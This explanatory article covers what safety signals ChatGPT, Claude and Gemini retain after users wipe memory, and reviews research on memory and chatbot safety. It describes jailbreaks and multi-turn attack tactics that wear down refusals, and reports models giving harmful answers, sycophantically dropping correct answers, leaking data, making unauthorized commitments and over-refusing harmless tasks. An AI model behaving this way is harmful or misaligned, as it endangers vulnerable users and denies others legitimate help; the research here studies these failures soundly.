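# Safety signals that chatbot providers keep outside user-controlled memory

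## What does a provider still hold after a user wipes a chatbot's memory?

Safety signals are information that a chatbot provider derives or keeps about a user or an account to prevent harm. The provider keeps them separate from the chatbot's memory, which personalises replies and which the user can read, edit and erase. The main chatbots concerned are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. All three let users delete conversations, clear what the chatbot remembers, and open a chat that never enters their history. The companies also keep some information that these controls do not affect, such as a score from a program that looks for signs of violence, or the record of a ban.

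How much a provider keeps after a user deletes everything they can depends mostly on whether an automated system flagged anything the user wrote. If nothing was flagged, the deleted text is normally gone within about a month. Otherwise, the provider can keep part of it for years, and OpenAI sets no time limit for content it has banned.

### Conversations, memory and safety signals

The language model behind a chatbot carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. When ChatGPT seems to recall a user's job, other software has looked up that detail and added it to the model's input along with the new message. The information a chatbot has about a user therefore depends on what the company has stored and what its software retrieves.

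Most obviously, the provider still holds the user's prompts, the chatbot's replies and any uploaded files. Saved chats stay in a ChatGPT account until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's help page *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

Software builds user-controlled memory largely from that text but stores the memory separately. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory includes a list of saved items, details drawn from past chats, and a summary that the user can correct. Claude's memory is a list of topics that the user can open, change or delete. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not store sensitive matters such as health, religion or politics by default, and it never stores criminal history or immigration status, even on request. Those limits apply to memory, and a safety system that looks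 for signs of self-harm could not work under them because it has to notice a person's state of health.

A temporary chat, which Anthropic calls an incognito chat, stays out of the user's history and cannot create memories. The provider still receives the text, runs its checks and keeps a copy for a while, though people often assume the chat leaves no trace.

### The main kinds of safety signal

Some safety signals are conversations that the provider has not yet deleted. OpenAI may keep a copy of every temporary chat for safety purposes, and a limited number of its staff and contractors may view users' content for reasons that include investigating abuse.

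Other retained signals are numbers. A classifier is a model that assigns content, or a whole account, to a category such as "self-harm" or "under 18", usually with a score. If a message scores 0.94 for self-harm on a scale from 0 to 1, the company can store that score separately and keep it after the message is deleted. Classifiers can also trigger immediate action. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes detection models that flag harmful content and filters that may then block Claude's reply.

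An account flag marks the whole account and can lead to review, restriction, a ban or different treatment by the chatbot. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides to ban an account. Classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files) pick out an account or a conversation. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, send it for closer investigation, or find an offence that warrants a ban. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists past or repeat violations among the factors in choosing a penalty, and the company can consider those only if it keeps some record of them.

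As a milder measure, Anthropic may apply "enhanced safety filters" to users who repeatedly break its rules. These filters make its detection models more sensitive for those users, and Anthropic removes them after a period with few or no violations. While the filters are on, Claude is more likely to block a given prompt from one of these users than the same prompt from someone else, though nothing in either person's memory explains the difference.

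Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 11.4 million accounts banned between January and June 2026, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. Anthropic can also ban an account for signing up from an unsupported location, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, so the number of bans is a poor guide to how many people it considers dangerous.

A provider can also predict something the user never stated or stated falsely, usually their age. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* confirms that the company uses age prediction to decide which accounts get extra safeguards and fewer features.

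A provider can also hold notes that carry over between conversations. OpenAI announced such notes, called safety summaries, in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) defines them as "short, factual notes about earlier safety-relevant context". The company keeps them for a limited time, but the announcement does not specify how many days. OpenAI says they are not a form of general long-term memory.

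A provider may also hold records that tie a new account to a banned one. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and take steps to detect and stop new ones. This requires keeping some identifier, such as a phone number, after the account is closed.

### One user wipes everything

Suppose an adult has personal ChatGPT and Claude accounts and switched off model training on both on the first day. In April 2026, the user sent each chatbot a message that an automated system flagged as a breach of the provider's usage rules. The rest of the history is recipes, spreadsheets and conversations from a few bad nights. In December, the user decides to clear it all.

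The user first deletes every chat. The chats disappear from ChatGPT immediately, nobody can restore them, and OpenAI schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, except for chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account or must keep longer for security or legal reasons. The first exception applies to people who have allowed training, so it should not affect this user, but the security exception might. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* and *US privacy policy* both say, in the same wording, that the company may retain content or an account's data after a ban for breaking its usage policies. Neither sets a limit in months or years. If the April flag led to no ban, that clause does not apply, but both policies also allow longer retention for security reasons and to address abuse, and those terms are broad. Neither policy gives a separate retention period for classification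 scores.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* is more specific. It gives the same 30 days for an ordinary deleted chat, but if Anthropic's systems have flagged a chat as a violation, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. If both periods start when the chat is flagged, the text this user typed in April 2026 could stay on Anthropic's systems until April 2028, and the score until April 2033. The company could therefore hold the score for up to five years without the text. If the classifier had mistaken a novelist's research for a plan, nobody could check the conversation and find the mistake. Both periods could be longer, because Anthropic also reserves the right to keep chats for as long as it needs them to combat violations, resolve disputes or comply with the law.

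Some of the data that remains at this stage is unrelated to safety. Files that the user saved to ChatGPT's Library remain until the user deletes them there. If the user pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Claude, Anthropic keeps the data tied to that feedback for five years. Memory is also still intact in both products, because deleting a chat does not necessarily delete what the chatbot remembered from it. However, Anthropic's older memory system, which some Enterprise customers still have, removes a conversation's contents from memory when the user deletes the conversation.

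Next the user clears memory. In ChatGPT, this means deleting the remembered information in the memory summary and any saved memories. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but leaves the source in place. OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. In Claude, the user must choose "Reset memory", which permanently deletes every entry, including those in separate projects. "Pause memory" stops Claude from using its memory but keeps all of it.

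The order of these operations matters in ChatGPT. If someone clears memory but keeps the old chats, ChatGPT may build new memories from those chats once memory is back on. This user avoided that by deleting the chats first.

After emptying memory, the user switches it off, so neither chatbot will form new memories or use old ones to personalise a reply. If the ChatGPT account has a separate setting for referring to past chats, turning that off schedules whatever ChatGPT had drawn from them for deletion within 30 days. However, OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* states, "Turning off memory and personalization features does not disable safety features" that may draw on limited context in rare, high-risk situations. The same page says ChatGPT may still use information from prior conversations for limited safety and security purposes, and OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* repeats the warning.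 So if one of the bad nights produced a safety summary, ChatGPT can still use it with memory off for as long as the summary lasts. The age estimate is also outside memory, since OpenAI's privacy policies list it under legal duties and protection from harm, separately from personalisation.

Anthropic's memory page has no equivalent statement about Claude. But the enhanced filters also work independently of user-controlled memory, because they depend on the user's record of violations. If this user had broken the rules repeatedly, turning memory off would not return the filters to normal, but a period of good behaviour would.

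Last, the user opens a temporary chat and selects "Unpersonalized", which can't be changed once the conversation starts. ChatGPT then works without memories, custom instructions or plugins, and the chat isn't saved to the history or used to train models. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and its privacy policies allow longer where safety or the law requires it. The safety features that may use earlier context remain on in this chat too.

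Claude's incognito chats neither use nor add to memory, but according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, Claude can still read the preferences and custom styles in the user's profile. If a user once wrote "I live with bipolar disorder, please be direct" in their preferences, Claude can still read that in an incognito chat. Anthropic keeps the conversation for 30 days by default. For business customers, who have separate terms, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* states explicitly that a flag overrides automatic deletion of an incognito chat. The consumer page applies its two-year and seven-year retention periods to any flagged chat, with no exception for incognito ones.

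This final step, unlike the earlier deletions, adds to what the providers hold. Each company now has a copy of a new conversation, and its classifiers have had new text to score.

### How Gemini differs

The ChatGPT and Claude figures don't apply to Google. Under the October 2026 version of its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, and keeps temporary chats with the account for only 72 hours. It uses that time to respond with the last 24 hours of the chat as context, and to protect itself, its users and the public.

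Human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, partly to improve the service and partly to deal with breaches of its rules. Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes everything. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors, so the contractors' copy should no longer count against a particular person. Google does not give the same assurance about chats that its own employees review.

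Temporary chats are also less sealed than 72 hours suggests. Google says it may use them, with the help of human reviewers, to protect the public, and it says elsewhere in the notice that reviewed chats last up to three years. Whether the longer period covers a temporary chat that someone has read for safety reasons is left open. These are the periods that the three companies publish for personal accounts:

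| What the provider holds | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat after the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No figure in the notice |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days | 30 days by default | 72 hours |
| Text after a violation or human review | No limit given for banned content | Up to 2 years for flagged chats | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats |
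| Classification scores | No figure | Up to 7 years for flagged chats | No figure |

The empty cells mean that OpenAI and Google publish no retention period for scores, not that they discard them quickly. Google says it may keep some data longer for security and to prevent fraud and abuse, but doesn't specify which data or for how long. Anthropic's seven years looks severe by comparison partly because only Anthropic publishes a figure.

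### Deleting the account as well

A user can go further and close the account. At OpenAI, this frees the email address, and usually the phone number, for a new ChatGPT account after 30 days. OpenAI does not promise to remove the number after 30 days if it disabled the account for breaking its terms or policies. A retained number is a simple and effective way to recognize the holder of a banned account who tries to sign up with it again.

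Small records remain even for users who have done nothing wrong. Each phone number can verify the first key to OpenAI's developer interface (API) on at most three accounts, and deleting an account does not reset the count. OpenAI also keeps an audit record of any request to erase personal data, to show that it complied.

Anthropic lets people it has banned log in to delete their accounts or export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. Its two-year and seven-year retention periods depend on the flag and don't start from any action by the user. Anthropic's retention page mentions no exception for closed accounts.

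## Why keep safety signals apart from the memory users control?

There are three arguments for keeping warning signs out of ordinary memory, where users could see and delete them. A reset can erase context that changes the meaning of a later request, users may want to edit what the record says about them, and memory designed to personalize replies may be a poor guide to danger. Most of the experimental evidence concerns the third argument.

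### Context lost in a reset

A user might tell ChatGPT on Monday that they want to die, delete the chat, and ask on Thursday how many painkillers are dangerous. A nursing student might ask exactly the same question. OpenAI says it writes safety summaries because a later conversation "may appear benign" without the earlier context.

There is decent evidence that the same answer can be safe for one person and unsafe for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. OpenAI's o3 model then rated each answer twice on a seven-point scale, once without any information about the user and once with a user profile. Adding the profile lowered the rating for highly vulnerable users from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The team did not check o3's ratings against human raters at scale,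 so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

It is less clear whether a chatbot answers better once it has the context. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) compared eight models that handle both images and text, and found that they scored higher on all five safety dimensions when given the user's background. Without it, the models gave stock advice such as consulting a professional. But when Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question, the gap between the two ratings did not close, even when professionals had chosen the facts for their relevance to safety. A safety summary is also a handful of facts, so it may recover only part of what a reset removes. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) found that models failed to adapt to a user's profile. It suggested building profiles from earlier chats but did not test this.

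Acting early on a warning seems to help within a single conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 simulated mental-health conversations with nine chatbots. The chatbots' worrying behaviour increased from turn to turn, but replacing one bad reply with a calmer one lowered the scores for that behaviour over the next five turns. The conversations lasted ten turns at most and involved no memory of the user, so they can't show whether a warning is still useful days later.

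### A record that its subject can edit

Someone planning to hurt a former partner has an obvious motive to delete a note about earlier threats. A person in crisis may want to delete a safety note out of shame or to get a direct answer. Either deletion would remove the safeguard when it is most needed. Editing could be worse, because a user could add a line such as "works as a toxicologist" to give later questions about poison an innocent explanation.

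This is a good argument against easy deletion, but a determined person can still evade the record by opening another account or switching to a chatbot that doesn't have it. A note that the user can't delete may also lose its effect during the conversation. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave models harmful tasks along with a short self-description, sometimes adding the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Several models refused more often when that sentence was present. When Yildirim also added a jailbreak, a prompt that tells the model to ignore its restrictions, DeepSeek 3.2 refused none of the tasks, regardless of what it had been told about the user. But under the same jailbreak, Gemini 3 Flash refused 40.9% of tasks with the disclosure and 26.7% with no self-description.

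Keeping the record where users can't delete it therefore mostly prevents casual removal by someone who clears the chatbot's memory on a bad night and doesn't think to open a second account. That may well be the more common case, but these studies don't measure how often it happens.

### How innocent memories make harmful requests look legitimate

In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether truthful, harmless memories make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. They used the long chat histories of ten fictional people, which covered work, hobbies and plans, and connected five language models to five memory systems. Each system stored details from the histories and retrieved three for each request. The 750 requests came mostly from existing safety tests and covered eight categories, including self-harm, abuse, and medical and financial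 wrongdoing. For comparison, each model also answered the same requests with no information about the user.

The team measured the share of requests that drew a harmful answer. An automated detector judged whether each answer was harmful, and it agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160 responses.

| Model | Harmful answers without memory | With memory (range across five systems) |
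|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Memory raised the average rate of harmful answers in all 25 combinations. The self-harm results are the most relevant here, and some show large increases. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, gave harmful answers to 1% of self-harm requests without memory and to between 20% and 40% with it.

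The rate of harmful answers also rose with the number of retrieved memories. With GPT-4o-mini and a memory system called LDAgent, the rate was 25.1% with one memory, 28.1% with three, 30.2% with five and 31.2% with ten. With a second system, MemOS, it rose from 26.4% to 31.9% over the same range. Abuse was an exception, with harmful answers falling from 52% without memory to about 47% with ten memories.

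When Guo and colleagues added conversations about a single theme, such as depression or money trouble, the rate rose mainly for requests that matched the theme. So retrieving more memories may be risky largely because one of them is more likely to fit the request. A memory that fits gives the model an innocent explanation for the request. In one example, the model had a record that the user went hiking and treated a malicious request as a question about campfires. The team calls this "intent legitimation" and found some evidence of it in Qwen3-8B's internal representations, where retrieved memories moved harmful requests closer to harmless ones.

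They then rewrote the requests to suit each character's life. Harmful answers were most common for Deborah, who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant emotionally. With Qwen3-235B and MemOS, the share of harmful answers to her requests rose from 15.8% without memory to 40.8% with it. For Evan, whose chats were mostly about daily routine, the share rose from 6.6% to 15.9%.

The experiment has limits. The histories are partly synthetic, each request stands alone, and the memory systems differ from those of ChatGPT and Claude. All five models are now well behind the best available. Some of the "harmful" requests are mild, such as one asking why the president is so stupid, so the overall percentages mix serious failures with trivial ones.

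### What happens as memory grows

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied AI assistants that handle thousands of separate tasks. They ran email assistants with and without memory through the same stream of real messages from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The assistants with memory committed more violations, such as leaking private information or making commitments without authority. But violations rose over time even without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. The team treats this comparison only as a realism check.

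Their main experiment holds the test fixed. They replayed the first ℓ messages of a stream, froze the memory, and gave the assistant 40 harmless test messages, repeating this after every 200 messages. A test message counted as a memory-induced violation only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the matching reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content came from a retrieved memory. The rate is then

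q(ℓ) = test messages with a memory-induced violation ÷ all test messages

Because the test messages stay the same, a rise in q(ℓ) should come from the memory. The team tried eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. On the invented streams, designs that search the whole history for related material reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5, while a design that keeps only recent messages mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on Enron were lower, at 0.05 to 0.15, but also tended to rise. The upward trend remained when the messages were shuffled, so the amount of stored content mattered more than its order.

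These rates don't estimate how often assistants fail in practice, partly because the team chose some test messages that had already caused problems in a pilot. The automated judge also raised many false alarms. In an audited sample, a human annotator confirmed 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations the judge had flagged. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors inflate every rate equally and so can't create a trend. That is less certain for the 26 errors in which the judge mistook a user's own stored data for someone else's, because a fuller memory gives the judge more chances to make that mistake.

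In a further test, which needed no judge, the team planted unique passwords and keys in the files of software agents and checked whether the agents exposed them. For all seven combinations of model and platform, exposure rose with the amount of routine developer conversation in memory. With GPT-5.4, it levelled off at 10% of tasks on one platform and reached 30% on the other. Leaked passwords and mixed-up patient records are very different from self-harm, so this study is weaker evidence about dangerous conversations than the one by Guo and colleagues.

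Memory can also make a model more likely to agree with the user. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one that the user had favoured earlier. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and 18.1% to 41.2% of the time when a memory system supplied extracts. The extracts tended to keep the user's mistake and omit the assistant's correction. A chatbot's memory might likewise record that a user feels better on 500 calories a day but omit the warning that followed. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real context from 38 people and found that a memory profile increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

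### From personalisation memory to a safety record

These experiments support caution about personalisation memory, but they do not prove that a separate safety record works. None of them tested whether giving a model a warning note that the user could not erase made its replies safer or reduced harm to anyone.

Clearing all memory can make a chatbot safer, because it removes the background that makes harmful requests look innocent. On average, the models that Guo and colleagues tested were safest with no memory at all. A reset makes the chatbot less safe only if it removes a warning that the model would have responded to appropriately.

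There may also be a simpler fix than a second record. Guo and colleagues had the system pick out memories that might excuse a request and remind the model not to use them that way. With GPT-4o-mini and MemOS, harmful answers fell from 28.7% to 19.6%, below the 23.1% without memory, and ordinary recall did not get worse. With another system, Amem, the rate fell only to 24.1% and recall got noticeably worse.

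A safety summary also reaches the model as stored text, so it can fail in some of the same ways. Al-Tawaha and colleagues recorded an outdated fact overriding a correction in the current message. A "user is suicidal" note could likewise override a user's statement that they have recovered.

### Good reasons to reset

Privacy is the most obvious reason, and it covers more than the secrets a person has typed. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, a 2026 paper on memory and privacy, describes a test with 288 invented cases in which the clues to a sensitive fact are spread across separate sessions. All six memory systems tested let the model combine such clues into a fact that no single session revealed. Users can't easily prevent this by deleting one revealing chat, so clearing everything is a sensible precaution.

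People also recover, and advice from an assistant with memory can lag behind. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from chat histories donated by 22 people and ran each through 60 sessions with an assistant that had memory. Halfway through, the simulated user had a crisis. Among users with anxiety who never mentioned the crisis again, 42% of the advice given once they were ready for longer-term support lagged behind their recovery. The figures were 26% after suicidal thoughts and 19% after self-harm. Memory didn't ensure good care either. In the suicidal-thoughts simulations, 59% of the sessions assessed lacked support that clinicians expected, most often a follow-up or a plan. The study used a single mid-sized model with ordinary memory, so a better model with a purpose-built note might do better. Still, people who have recovered might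 want a clean start so that they aren't treated as patients long after getting well.

On a shared account, the record may describe someone else. If a teenager writes about self-harm on the family account, the chatbot may later be guarded when a parent who works as a nurse asks about overdoses. Its reply might also reveal what the teenager wrote. Even when only one person uses the account, a crime writer's months of questions about poison can look like preparation. The writer may clear the memory to stop one book from affecting the next conversation.

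An old signal can also affect harmless requests. Yildirim found that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks with no self-description, 38.1% with a bland one, and 46.0% when it included the sentence about a mental health condition. There was some benefit on harmful tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's average completion score fell from 13.7% to 9.7%. This runs against the pattern in the memory experiments, perhaps because a bland self-description does not make a harmful request seem justified. But the extra refusals only hurt a user with a psychiatric history who wants help with an ordinary task.

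The strongest objection is that users can't correct mistakes in a record the provider keeps out of their reach, whereas they can correct ordinary memory in a minute. Those mistakes may concern something as serious as suicide or violence. People who learn that a reset doesn't erase everything may also stop confiding in the chatbot, which would leave the safety system with less to detect.

### Narrow scope, expiry and serious cases only

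OpenAI limits its safety summaries in ways that partly address this problem. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, they expire, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The narrow scope keeps most of a person's private life out of the record. Expiry helps someone who has recovered, if the note expires soon enough. The restriction to serious cases should prevent a note about a bad week from affecting an unrelated request, such as help with a spreadsheet.

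OpenAI says it may also explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety, where students and professionals have many legitimate reasons to ask questions that sound alarming.

These limits help the crime writer and the nurse least, because their questions fall within the note's scope, may come before it expires, and concern a serious danger. The model must then decide whether to rely on the note or accept an innocent explanation. How often it decides wrongly depends on error rates as well as the rules for using the note.

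Some of the remaining harm comes from secrecy, but a provider can keep safety notes separate from user-controlled memory without hiding them. It could show users the note and let them add an explanation, such as "this was for a novel", without letting them delete it. The main objection is that someone planning violence would learn which remarks to avoid. This concern is serious for threats against others but weaker for self-harm, where the note mostly repeats what the person has already told the chatbot.

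## How does a warning sign carry from one conversation to the next?

ChatGPT carries a warning sign between conversations in a safety summary, a text that a model writes after one chat and that ChatGPT can use in a later one. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT gave safe replies more often after the updates that introduced these summaries. OpenAI has not published the rates before and after the updates, or how often a summary leads ChatGPT to treat someone with unwarranted suspicion.

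### From Monday's message to Thursday's reply

Take the earlier example of the user who writes on Monday that they want to die and asks about painkillers on Thursday. For Monday to affect Thursday's answer, OpenAI's systems have to notice the first message, record it, keep the record, bring it back and change the reply. OpenAI described parts of this process in its May 2026 announcement and left out others:

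| Step | What OpenAI has described | What it has not described |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others; mental health experts advised on when to create a note | The trigger, the threshold, and whether one message is enough |
| Writing the note | A model trained for safety reasoning writes it | Which model, when it runs, and whether a person ever checks the result |
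| Contents | Short, factual and limited to safety | Length, format, any example, and whether the note includes dates or the user's own explanation |
| Storage | A limited time | The number of days, and whether a new warning restarts the period |
| Bringing it back | Only when relevant to a serious safety concern | Which system judges relevance, and at what point |
| Changing the reply | ChatGPT may calm the situation, refuse details or suggest something safer | How ChatGPT weighs the note against an innocent explanation |

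All of these steps can still happen when the user has turned memory off.

The missing trigger matters most because it determines who gets a note. The experts who advised OpenAI include psychiatrists and psychologists who specialise in suicide prevention, self-harm and forensic work, but even experts sometimes disagree about when a conversation becomes dangerous. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, had five experienced psychologists mark where risk appeared in simulated conversations. They usually chose the same turn, and when they disagreed, their marks were about two turns apart on average. A trigger that fires two turns early would create notes about more people, including some whose next messages would have shown that they were describing a film.

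Software could bring a note back in two obvious ways. It could add the note to ChatGPT's input in every conversation and rely on ChatGPT to ignore it when it's irrelevant, but then the note is present even when the user wants help with a spreadsheet. Alternatively, a separate system could check each new message and fetch the note only if the message looks dangerous. But Thursday's question may look harmless without the note, so this check would miss the cases the notes are for unless it compared the message with the note. OpenAI tested ordinary chats with notes added, which fits the first design but doesn't prove that ChatGPT works that way.

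Once ChatGPT has the note, it follows an approach that OpenAI calls safe completion, in which it refuses the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest with care. On Thursday it might withhold the dose, ask how the user is and suggest a crisis line, but it would give the dose to a nursing student who asked the same question and had no such note.

None of this requires a human reviewer. OpenAI has not said whether a safety summary can lead to an account flag or whether its reviewers can read the notes.

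In October 2026, OpenAI announced another use of earlier chats. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be more cautious about sharing information that someone could misuse if the user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, an Italian report on the same announcement, adds that this can affect questions that look entirely harmless. OpenAI does not define a warning sign, and neither report connects the change to safety summaries, though such summaries would be an obvious way to implement it.

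ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after this happens several times. To do that, the company has to keep a count of these ended chats for each account. The count carries over from one conversation to the next, as a note does, though it is a much cruder signal.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI tested ChatGPT on conversations that imitate difficult, high-risk situations and counted how often it gave the intended safe reply. In tests that spanned several conversations, its performance improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. Those figures are for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI also tested other models but gives no figures for them.

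The announcement also reports gains of 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. Unlike the first pair, these gains measure how well ChatGPT connects the parts of one long conversation, where the model already has the earlier messages and needs no note.

The 52% and 39% figures measure the combined effect of two changes OpenAI made in the same set of updates. It introduced the notes and trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to run the newly trained model on the same dangerous scenarios with and without notes. It made that comparison for everyday chats but has not published one for the high-risk cases.

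OpenAI also doesn't say whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. If ChatGPT originally gave a safe reply in 40% of the harm-to-others tests, a relative gain of 52% would raise that to 60.8%, while a gain of 52 points would raise it to 92%.

Because no pass rate can exceed 100%, the reported gains limit how high the original rates could have been. For harm to others, the original rate was at most 66% if the gain is relative and at most 48% if it is in percentage points. For suicide and self-harm, the limits are 72% and 61%. So before the update, ChatGPT failed at least a third of the tests on harm to others and more than a quarter of those on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose hard cases, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. There is no similar way to work out how often ChatGPT fails now.

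Areias and colleagues reported their results much more fully. They work for Sword Health, a digital health company, and tested a safety system the company had built. A classifier reads each message along with the earlier ones. A reasoning model then checks anything the classifier flags, to screen out metaphors, exaggeration and accounts of past crises with no sign of current danger. If the danger seems real, the chatbot receives instructions for handling it. Psychologists judged the replies in 662 simulated conversations without knowing whether the system was on.

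The estimated share of appropriate responses rose from 62.9% to 88.5% with GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from China. The relative gains of 41% and 209% are a misleading way to compare the two models on their own, because both finished at almost the same level.

Areias and colleagues also reported that their system missed 8% of the dangerous conversations and flagged 15% of the safe ones. Qwen3.5-27B overreacted 8.1% of the time with the system on, up from 6.5% without it, while GPT-5-chat showed no clear change. These estimates are rough. Without the system, GPT-5-chat's rate of appropriate responses could plausibly have been anywhere from 28% to 86%. The study covered only single conversations, so it can't confirm that OpenAI's notes work, but it does show that a company can publish baselines and false alarm rates for this kind of system.

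### False alarms, outside tests and real outcomes

OpenAI's closest measure of unwanted effects is a test of everyday chats, in which users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without safety summaries. This is some reassurance for people who use the chatbot for ordinary tasks, such as working on a spreadsheet.

It is much less reassuring for the nurse, the crime writer or someone who has recovered from a crisis and has a question about medication. A more useful test would pair a note with an innocent but ambiguous question and count the unnecessary refusals. Yildirim's experiment gives reason to expect some, since a single sentence about a mental health condition made models refuse more harmless tasks. An average over everyday chats could also hide the problem, because users' overall preferences would hardly change if a note spoiled one reply in a thousand.

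No outside group appears to have tested safety summaries. Doing so would be hard, because a tester would have to build up a worrying history on an account, wait, and then guess from ChatGPT's replies whether a summary existed. The closest independent evidence is about detection. Mint's *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?* reports that Common Sense Media, an American child-safety organisation, tried more than 4,000 prompts on the teenage version of ChatGPT and found that its safety features did not reliably detect mental health crises. The test did not examine safety summaries, but if they depend on the same detection, they will miss the same crises.

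OpenAI has published nothing on whether the notes change what happens to people. This would be hard to find out because suicide and serious violence are rare among users, and the company seldom learns what someone did after closing the app. If it introduced a change gradually, OpenAI could at least compare smaller outcomes, such as how many people open the crisis resources ChatGPT offers or stop using ChatGPT after a guarded reply.

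### A factuality score of 4.34

OpenAI also evaluated the notes themselves. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations, and the company interprets these scores as showing that the notes are generally accurate. It does not explain who or what did the grading, or how a 4 differs from a 3.

Very different sets of notes could average 4.34. Suppose the lowest possible score is 1. If every note scored either 5 or 4, about 66% fell one point short, perhaps because of a small slip, which would be tolerable. If every note scored either 5 or 1, about 16.5%, or roughly one in six, got the lowest score and might be seriously wrong. The actual distribution is probably somewhere between these two, but the average alone can't show where.

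The notes could easily contain mistakes. A user who writes that their brother wants to die might get a note about their own suicidal thoughts. If a user mentions at thirty-five that they attempted suicide at nineteen, the note might leave out the date. The high relevance score doesn't rule out such mistakes, because a false statement that someone is suicidal is still highly relevant to safety. That relevance may even make the mistake worse, because ChatGPT is supposed to use the note when the subject is serious. Neither score covers dangerous conversations for which no note exists.

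Users can usually see a mistake in an ordinary reply and object straight away, but they may never see a mistaken safety summary, which can affect every relevant chat until it expires. Whether they can demand a copy depends on data-protection law. They might notice only that ChatGPT has become oddly guarded about medication. They could correct the mistake by writing "that was my brother", but only if they guessed what the summary contained.

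### Keeping a number instead of a note

A provider could also carry risk forward as a score that rises and falls as the user writes. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested this within single conversations in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They looked for what they call conversational risk accumulation, in which a conversation as a whole breaks the rules, but each message stays below the alarm level and only a score that uses the history exceeds it.

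Their simplest score adds up three measurements after each turn:

score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × compliance

Drift is the distance in meaning between the user's opening request and the current state of the conversation. Disclosure measures how complete a picture the chatbot has revealed of a person or organisation. The most sensitive details count seven times as much as public ones, and the measure climbs faster as the picture nears completion. Compliance goes up when the chatbot refuses less often than it did a few turns earlier. All three range from 0 to 1, and the suggested warning level is 0.45.

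To test this, the team generated 1,200 conversations with eight user messages each. Half built up to something harmful by splitting a forbidden request into innocent pieces, wearing down the chatbot's refusals, or collecting scattered details about a person. The other half were harmless and covered the same topics. A later set of 2,000 added two more tactics, role-play and burying a harmful request among long harmless ones.

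The weighted score ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one only 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. It did even worse against attacks written by people, because ordinary chats move between topics, which the drift measurement counts as a sign of danger.

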